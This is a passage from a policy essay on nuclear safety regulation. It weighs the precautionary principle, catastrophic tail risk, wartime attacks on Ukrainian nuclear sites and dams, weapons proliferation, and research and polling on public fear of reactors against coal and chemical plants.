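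Sunstein's objection depends on what replaces the reactor. He dismissed solar power and other renewables in a footnote, citing feasibility and expense. Renewables have become far cheaper since then, so a country with plenty of wind, sun and storage could now refuse to build a reactor without taking on an equally frightening risk, though a country that would burn coal instead could not. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent* defends the principle against a related charge, that it can't serve as a consistent decision rule. Even a consistent rule would have to compare the reactor with its replacement.

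Sunstein also defended two narrower principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). The first calls for special precautions against the worst case when an outcome could be catastrophic. Under the second, regulators should pay to keep the option of preventing a harm later if it would be irreversible and they don't know how large or likely it is.

Both principles support some spending on reactors, such as a containment able to hold a melted core, or a sea wall with foundations strong enough to support a higher wall later. But the second also counts against rushing to close a working reactor. Once its owner begins dismantling it, the country loses the option of running it, and if coal replaces its output, the carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries.

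### Losses with no upper limit

The economist Martin Weitzman made the most formal case for treating some catastrophes differently. Suppose a loss of $1 billion has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, and each loss ten times larger is only five times rarer. Losses of $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion then add $10 million, $20 million and $40 million to the expected yearly loss, and each further tenfold increase in size doubles the amount added. As with the heavy-tailed costs of nuclear accidents, the expected loss is infinite unless something limits how large a loss can be. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis does not work when the expected loss is infinite.

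Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that ignorance alone can produce this result. If nobody knows how sensitive the climate is, any forecast that accounts for the uncertainty must make extreme outcomes more likely, and collecting more data doesn't fully remove the problem. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on the kind of uncertainty and on how much people would give up to avoid a tiny chance of ruin.

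A reactor doesn't meet the most important condition, because it contains a finite amount of radioactive material. Roughly a third of the caesium in the Chernobyl core escaped, so a complete release would have been about three times as large. If five times as many people also lived downwind, the LNT estimate of 16,000 to 27,000 deaths would rise to 240,000 to 405,000. This is a rough guess at an extreme case, and a crowded pool of used fuel can hold more caesium than a reactor core, but the harm would still be limited and fall far short of the collapse of a civilisation. Fossil-fuel electricity probably kills about as many people as this estimate every year or two, even if its death rates elsewhere are no higher than in Europe.

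Weitzman's own example was climate change, for which nobody can state a maximum loss with much confidence. If his theorem applies to the choice between energy sources, it is an argument against coal and gas. One coal plant the size of a large reactor emits about 8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly a five-thousandth of the world's total, so its share of a loss that may have no limit is small. Wind and solar farms have neither the climate risk of coal and gas nor the accident risk of a reactor, so Weitzman's argument gives no reason to prefer a reactor to them.

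Reactor accidents call for something like insurance. Sunstein observes that most people would rather lose $20 for certain than take a 1 per cent chance of losing $1,980, even though the average loss from the gamble is slightly smaller, at $19.80. Similarly, a government might reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid another Fukushima, particularly if a small country would have to bear the whole cost.

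### When the damage is deliberate

A probabilistic safety assessment (PSA) can include a burst pipe because engineers know how often pipes burst. They have no similar figure for how often saboteurs or armies will attack, so a PSA usually leaves these attacks out. An attacker can also choose the worst moment and deliberately disable backups that analysts treat as independent. In the extreme case, a war can cause several layers of protection to fail together.

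Russian forces seized the six-reactor Zaporizhzhia plant in southern Ukraine in March 2022. The operators shut down all six reactors at least four years ago, but the pumps still need electricity to cool the fuel. The plant had ten outside power lines before the war. The main 750-kilovolt line has been out of service since 24 March 2026, which left a single 330-kilovolt line, according to Xinhua's *Ceasefire begins to restore external power supply to Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant* (2026).

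That line failed on 25 November. World Nuclear News' *Zaporizhzhia's external power supply restored* (2026) reports that four of the plant's 19 emergency diesel generators started automatically, and that staff later switched off two of them and the site's heating to save fuel. Workers could repair the line only after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) arranged a local ceasefire, the ninth of its kind. The plant got its outside power back on 5 December.

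The Zaporizhzhia plant has lost all outside power at least 28 times during the war, or about six times a year. That is about sixty times the rate for the invented reactor in the earlier PSA example. One outage, which ended in September, lasted 18 days. The diesel supply is also precarious. The plant received 100 tonnes on 1 December, reportedly its first delivery since March, according to Xinhua's *9th local ceasefire takes effect at Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, repairs completed* (2026).

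None of the 28 losses of power has led to core damage, partly because of the generators and partly because the reactors had been shut down. Four years after shutdown, decay heat is less than 0.02 per cent of full power, so a crew without pumps would have days or weeks to act instead of hours. The iodine-131 has also decayed away, although most of the caesium remains. An attack on a running reactor would be far more dangerous, particularly if fighting prevented evacuation or kept firefighters from reaching the site.

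In February 2025 a drone pierced the steel arch that covers the ruined reactor at Chernobyl. Ukraine blamed Russia, while members of the Russian parliament called the strike a Ukrainian provocation, as Попов (2026) reports in *Германия выделит €50 млн на ремонт атакованного дроном саркофага ЧАЭС*. More than 100 rescuers worked for two weeks in half-hour shifts to put out the fire, according to El Imparcial's *Bomberos de Chernóbil trabajaron en turnos de 30 minutos* (2026). Radiation levels outside did not rise, but the IAEA later found that the arch had lost its two main safety functions.

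The repair will cost about €500 million and has to be finished by 2030, before corrosion sets in. The G7 countries plan to provide €260 million of it, as Mukhina (2026) reports in *G7 pledges 260 million euros to repair Chornobyl's shield*. In June 2026 another drone badly damaged a building at a used fuel storage site in the Chernobyl exclusion zone, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA warning after drone hits used fuel facility near Chernobyl* (2026).

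The deadliest of these attacks was on the Kakhovka dam on the Dnipro river, which collapsed on 6 June 2023 while Russian forces controlled it. Most outside investigators think an explosion inside the structure destroyed it, though Russia blames Ukrainian shelling. Officials on the two sides counted fewer than 100 deaths between them, but the Associated Press later found evidence of hundreds in the occupied town of Oleshky alone. The Ukrainian government and the United Nations put the damage and losses at nearly $14 billion. The collapse also drained the reservoir that supplied Zaporizhzhia's cooling water, so the plant had to drill wells.

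So far in the war, the destruction of one dam has done much more harm than all the attacks on nuclear sites. Five years without a release from Zaporizhzhia is encouraging but weak evidence about the next war, in which the reactors might be running or an army might want a release.

### Dams and chemical works as targets

Armies have long attacked dams and dykes. A large dam is hard to break, but nothing contains the water once it fails. British bombers breached two German dams in 1943 and killed about 1,600 people, many of them forced labourers. In 1938 the Chinese government broke the dykes of the Yellow River to stop a Japanese advance. By most estimates the flood and the hunger and disease that followed killed hundreds of thousands of Chinese civilians, more than any plausible attack on a single reactor would kill.

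Chemical works are easier to damage. A storage tank has no containment building, and a cloud of chlorine or ammonia can reach homes within minutes. Shelling in March 2022 caused an ammonia leak at a fertiliser plant in Sumy, in north-eastern Ukraine, but it did little harm because the wind was blowing away from the city. Hackers can also attack a plant remotely. In 2017, they got into the emergency shutdown system of a Saudi petrochemical plant and were discovered after a mistake in their software shut the plant down.

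The rules on protecting hazardous sites don't closely match the danger. American nuclear plants must keep armed guards and test their defences in mock attacks. The federal programme for securing chemical sites against terrorism was much less strict, and Congress let it expire in July 2023. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions gives special protection to dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, because an attack could release "dangerous forces", but not to chemical works.

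Deliberate attack is a reason to protect every site that could kill thousands, and reactors already have more protection than most. It also adds to the case for safety measures that don't depend on estimating how likely an attack is. Westinghouse designed the AP1000 to cool itself for 72 hours without power or operators, which would cover a short outage but not one of 18 days. Fuel stores, spare pumps and a plan to shut reactors down early in a war would also help.

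The 2025 British review excluded security, so its findings about disproportionate rules don't cover guards, fences or hardening against attack. Some equipment serves both safety and security, such as a thick containment wall that protects against internal accidents and aircraft impacts. A regulator should therefore check whether a site's security depends on a safety rule before relaxing it.

### The link with weapons

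Nuclear power is more closely connected to nuclear bombs than any other way of generating electricity. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. Bombs generally need about 90 per cent, and the same type of centrifuge can produce both. Used fuel also contains plutonium, and a large reactor makes roughly 200 kilograms of it a year. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb, though plutonium from normal power-station fuel is difficult to handle and poorly suited to weapons. Britain's first nuclear power station, Calder Hall, made plutonium for weapons as well as electricity.

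This is a good reason for strict rules about enriching uranium, separating plutonium and keeping track of both. IAEA inspectors track these materials under safeguards agreements by measuring stocks, sealing containers and watching them with cameras. It is not a reason for stricter limits on accidents or routine doses. Reducing a neighbour's dose from 0.1 to 0.02 mSv a year does nothing to stop a government from building a bomb, and a country can have both very safe reactors and a secret weapons programme.

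The chemical industry also poses a weapons risk, because factories that make pesticides or plastics can use some of the same ingredients as makers of poison gas. Governments responded with a treaty and an international inspectorate, which are separate from the rules that protect workers and neighbours from leaks.

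## Public fear and consent

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer, tried to measure how much more risk people accept when they choose it. He assumed that society had already found an acceptable balance between danger and benefit by trial and error, so accident records would reveal it. For each activity he calculated the deaths per hour of exposure and a yearly benefit in dollars per person. He measured the benefit of a sport by what people spent on it, and the benefit of electricity by his estimate of how much poorer Americans would be without it.

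Starr concluded that people accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose than from those imposed on them. He also thought acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit makes eight times the risk acceptable.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's data and got different results. Acceptable risk rose with roughly the square of the benefit for chosen activities and with the sixth power for imposed ones. The two curves crossed, so no single ratio could describe the gap between them. Starr had only four data points for imposed risks, and he placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because it had no benefit to measure. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, while another reasonable method gave about $100.

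The method would have failed even with better data, because past behaviour shows only what people put up with, given what they knew and could afford. A family may live beside a refinery because the rent is low, or because nobody has told them what is in the tanks. Regulators have kept a much weaker version of Starr's idea. HSE, for example, tolerates ten times as much risk for a worker as for a member of the public, in every industry.

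### Asking people directly

For *How safe is safe enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues recruited 76 people in Oregon through the League of Women Voters, a civic group. The participants judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, and how much safer each ought to be. They also rated each one on nine scales, including how new it was, whether people chose the risk, whether they could control it, whether it killed many people at once, and how much dread it inspired.

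Many of the scores rose and fell together, so the researchers could summarise them with two factors. In most later studies, "dread" covers hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and often fatal. "Unknown risk" covers new, poorly understood hazards with delayed effects. Nuclear power had extreme scores on both factors.

In 1979 Slovic and his colleagues compared how several groups ranked the same 30 hazards, with 1 as the most dangerous. One group consisted of 15 experts who assessed risks professionally.

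| | League members | Students | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Other electric power | 18 | 19 | 9 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 7 |

The experts' rankings closely followed the number of deaths each hazard caused in a year. The League members and students estimated that nuclear power caused the fewest deaths of all 30 hazards in an ordinary year, so ignorance of its record does not fully explain their fear. They ranked it riskiest because they expected a bad year to be catastrophic. Radiation alone does not seem to have frightened them, since they ranked X-rays lower.

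Fifteen experts are too few to represent a profession, and hardly any of them can have specialised in more than a few of the hazards. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed this kind of research in 2001 and found little good evidence that experts in general judge risk differently from other people.

The findings on the public have held up better. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with 75 Americans recruited online in 2013. The ranking of risks had changed little, and nuclear power came second, behind handguns. Participants rated it the most dreaded, least controllable, least voluntary and most likely to be fatal of the 30 hazards. But it no longer seemed strange to them, and had dropped to tenth for unknown risk.

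Other results did not replicate. In 1978 participants wanted the biggest reductions in risk for the activities they thought most dangerous, but in 2013 they did not. The 2013 participants wanted nuclear power to be about two and a half times safer, cars five to eight times safer and skiing 7 to 12 times safer. The lower figure for nuclear power hardly suggests a public demand for special rules on reactors, but the skiing figure shows why answers from so few people are a poor guide to policy. The two factors account for 84 per cent of the variation in the hazards' average scores, but averages cannot explain why one person fears reactors and another does not.

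### Opinion in 2025 and 2026

People can fear nuclear power and still support it. Pew Research Center's *Support for expanding nuclear power is up in both parties since 2020* reports that about 60 per cent of Americans favoured building more reactors in spring 2025, up from 43 per cent in 2020. In November 2026, ecoAmerica's *Americans See Nuclear, Wind, and Solar as Key to Affordable Power* put support at 58 per cent. In the same survey, 73 per cent were concerned about health and safety and 72 per cent about waste, though both figures had fallen since 2018.

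The *2026 National Nuclear Energy Public Opinion Survey* (Bisconti, 2026) found that 77 per cent of respondents favoured nuclear energy, though most respondents held their opinion only "somewhat". The question offered no neutral answer, and Bisconti's firm advises on how to promote nuclear power.

Fewer people support a reactor near them than support nuclear power in general. Bisconti cites a 2026 Gallup poll in which 53 per cent of Americans opposed one in their area. In Britain, YouGov's *40 years on from the Chernobyl nuclear disaster, Britons are divided* found 51 per cent in favour of nuclear power and 29 per cent against. But in a survey described in Johnson's *Nuclear options* (2025), only 26 per cent would accept a reactor near them.

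Coal plants may be even less welcome than nuclear plants. *Most Support Building More Power Plants, But the Type of Plant Matters*, an undated poll by the conservative group America's New Majority Project, found that Americans supported a nuclear plant in their area by 46 to 44 per cent and opposed a coal plant by 55 to 36.

### Should rules follow the public's fears?

Stephen Breyer, an American judge who later joined the Supreme Court, argued in *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993) that frightened voters push politicians into passing strict laws, and that agencies then spend large sums on tiny risks. He described a lawsuit over a waste dump in New Hampshire that was already clean enough for a child to eat some of its soil on 70 days a year. One company fought a demand to spend another $9.3 million to raise that to 245 days, although the site was a swamp where no children played. Breyer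 wanted a small group of career officials, protected from political pressure, to move money towards the measures that save the most lives.

In *Risk within reason*, Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990) also complained that society overreacts to unlikely but striking dangers and neglects ordinary ones such as driving and diet. Sunstein attributes this overreaction to "probability neglect", in which people picture a terrible outcome so vividly that they hardly notice how unlikely it is. He thinks officials should correct mistaken fears with information and base rules mainly on expected harm.

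Slovic replies that the public means more by "risk" than the number of deaths. The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette, whom Vanderheiden quotes, objects that standard risk assessment tends to "disenfranchise the public", who ought to control policy in a democracy. Dan Kahan, a law professor, argues that people's values influence which facts they believe. In his research, people who distrust big business and inequality tend to see reactors as dangerous, while those who favour free markets and established authority tend not to. In 2006 he, Slovic and two colleagues criticised Sunstein for treating such judgements as errors.

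Sunstein answered that values cannot make a false belief about danger true. He is right, but a neighbour who objects because nobody asked her has not made a factual mistake. Officials should correct false beliefs and also respond to complaints about not being consulted. Kahan's theory also weakens the case for basing rules on public fear. If people's politics shape their view of the danger, their fear is weak evidence that the danger is real, and acting on it may impose one group's values on another.

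Information can change opinions, though perhaps not the information that Breyer and Sunstein had in mind. In 2025 Bisconti showed people a graph of how much of the time different power stations run, and the share strongly in favour of nuclear power rose from 29 to 44 per cent. In 2026 she tried eight written messages, four about safety, and the share rose only from 30 to 33 per cent. Both times she asked again straight after showing the material, so nobody knows whether either effect lasted.

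### Who bears the risk, who benefits and who had a say

The table compares three kinds of plant on the values that Slovic and Shrader-Frechette defend.

| | Nuclear plant | Coal plant | Chemical works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the risk | Uranium miners, neighbours, and people downwind after an accident | Miners, everyone who breathes the smoke, and people harmed by climate change | Workers and close neighbours |
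| Who benefits | Electricity users; local workers | Electricity users; local workers | Owners and customers, often far away; local workers |
| Who has a say | Voters and local residents, seldom people abroad | Voters and local residents, seldom people downwind | Local planners; neighbours may not know what the site stores |
| What people can do to protect themselves | Leave, often with hours to spare | Very little | Shelter or flee within minutes |
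| What later generations inherit | Used fuel, and sometimes contaminated land | Carbon dioxide and toxic ash | Long-lasting pollution at some sites |

An industrial society cannot function if every neighbour must agree to each plant. If each of 1,000 people independently had a 99 per cent chance of agreeing to a plant, the chance that all would agree would be about 1 in 23,000. A community can still consent through its council. Finnish law has given towns a veto over major nuclear sites, and in 2000 the council of Eurajoki voted 20 to 7 to accept a deep store for used fuel. Few of the many people killed by coal smoke had such a vote, and most lived too far from the plant to take part in a planning inquiry.

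Consent also requires honest information. Japan Today's *Chubu Electric Power execs resign over falsified quake safety data* reports that the utility manipulated earthquake safety data for two reactors over several years. Japanese utilities seek local agreement before restarting reactors, but people who agree on the basis of false data have not consented to the real risk. Chemical companies have kept neighbours ignorant too. Most people around the Bhopal works did not know what it stored, and the United States passed a law in 1986 to give communities that information.

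**Fair distribution.** The economist John Harsanyi, whom Vanderheiden also discusses, imagines a New Yorker who turns down a much better job in Chicago because the plane might crash. Harsanyi thinks this is irrational, and that it is also irrational to judge any policy only by its worst outcome. But the traveller would get the job in return for the risk, whereas a reactor's neighbours may bear the risk while a distant city uses most of the electricity. Local jobs, taxes and cheaper power can partly compensate the neighbours.

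Coal and chemical plants have the same problem, often worse. *Who's in Danger?* (2014), a report by an alliance of American environmental groups, found that the share of Black residents in the areas closest to high-risk chemical sites was 75 per cent above the national average. The worst unfairness in the nuclear industry was probably in the mines. American uranium mines employed many Navajo men in the 1940s and 1950s without warning them about lung cancer, and Congress did not agree to compensate them until 1990.

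People cannot see radiation or protect themselves from it by being careful, which helps to explain why they dread nuclear plants. But they have no more control over smoke from a coal plant, and they would have far less time to escape a cloud of chlorine than a release of radiation.

Used nuclear fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years, and nobody can ask the people who will live above it for their consent. But there is little enough of it to bury, and a leak from a deep store would mostly affect people nearby. The carbon dioxide from coal affects everyone, and the arsenic and mercury in coal ash never decay. *US poll finds support for deep geologic disposal* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that more than 80 per cent of Americans want a permanent solution for highly radioactive waste to be a national priority. American nuclear companies paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour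 towards disposal until 2014, but the government still has no permanent store. Coal companies never had to pay a similar charge for their carbon dioxide.

These values therefore support rules for all three plants, such as full disclosure, a vote for the host community, compensation and a fund for the waste. They give little support to a lower limit on routine doses at reactors, because a smaller dose does not give neighbours any say in whether the plant is there.

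### Is fear a harm in itself?

In 1992 the economist Paul Portney imagined a town called Happyville, whose 1,000 adults all believe that a natural substance in their water causes cancer. The world's best experts are sure the substance is harmless, but the residents don't believe them, and each is willing to pay $1,000 a year to have it removed. Should the town's environmental director spend the $1 million?

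There is a good case for taking public fear into account, because the fear is real and people would pay to end it. Distress was among the largest harms at Chernobyl and Fukushima, and a government that cares about people's lives cannot ignore it. Courts already award compensation for some losses that fear causes. Devanney, an engineer who campaigns against strict nuclear rules, writes that a bar in Key West received $600,000 after the Deepwater Horizon spill, although the oil never came within 700 miles of it.

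Reactors differ from Happyville's water in two ways. The cost of a reactor's filters usually falls on all electricity customers, not just the people who worry about it. And while a filter would end the fear in Happyville, few people near a reactor would notice if their dose fell from 0.1 to 0.02 mSv. A regulator who wants to spend money on reducing fear should first show that the measure reduces it. Otherwise anyone could get stricter rules imposed on a rival's product by frightening the public about it.

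Public fear can also turn one accident into a problem for the whole industry. Devanney quotes the physicist Edward Teller, who recalled that early designers expected a single accident to "wreck hopes for the peaceful atom". Devanney thinks they were wrong, because nuclear power survived a large release from a fire at Windscale in England in 1957 and an even larger one at Chernobyl. Even so, the industry lost many reactors. Italy closed its reactors after Chernobyl. Japan had 54 reactors before the Fukushima accident, and only 15 had restarted by October 2026, according to *Mapa de las centrales nucleares de Japón en 2026* (2026).

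An accident at one reactor can lead to the closure of others, and its owner does not pay for those closures. This is a legitimate reason to spend more on preventing accidents. If an accident closed 50 large reactors for ten years and gas plants replaced them, the extra air pollution would kill about 12,500 people at the European rate. If a reactor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing such an accident each year, eliminating that risk is worth about £250,000 a year at £2 million per death. American owners recognised the problem after Three Mile Island and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another.

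### Do strict rules make people more afraid?

Critics of strict rules argue that people see precautions as a sign of danger. If the authorities worry about a dose of 0.02 mSv, a reasonable person might conclude that it is harmful. Some evidence supports this. Peter Wiedemann and Holger Schütz found in 2005 that telling people about precautions against radiation from mobile phones made them more worried. Bisconti suspects that her safety messages had so little effect because they reminded people of danger.

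Relaxing the rules can alarm people too. Johnson warns that the public could see the British reforms as weakening safety, even where the technical case for them is sound. A government that has called a limit necessary for decades will struggle to explain why it no longer is.

American support for new reactors rose after 2020 while strict rules, including ALARA and the old dose limits, were still in force. In a 2022 survey of people living near American nuclear plants, which Bisconti also ran, 78 per cent said they would accept another reactor at the site. Some respondents work at the plants, and people who feared a plant may have moved away, but living with sirens and armed guards had not turned most respondents against their local plant. Airlines also have strict and very visible safety rules, yet Fox-Glassman and Weber found that dread of commercial flying had fallen considerably since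 1978, a period when crashes became much rarer.

The objection is therefore strongest against rules on tiny doses, which may make people afraid of radiation levels that carry almost no risk. It is weak against equipment that prevents accidents, because a serious accident would frighten people far more than the precautions would.
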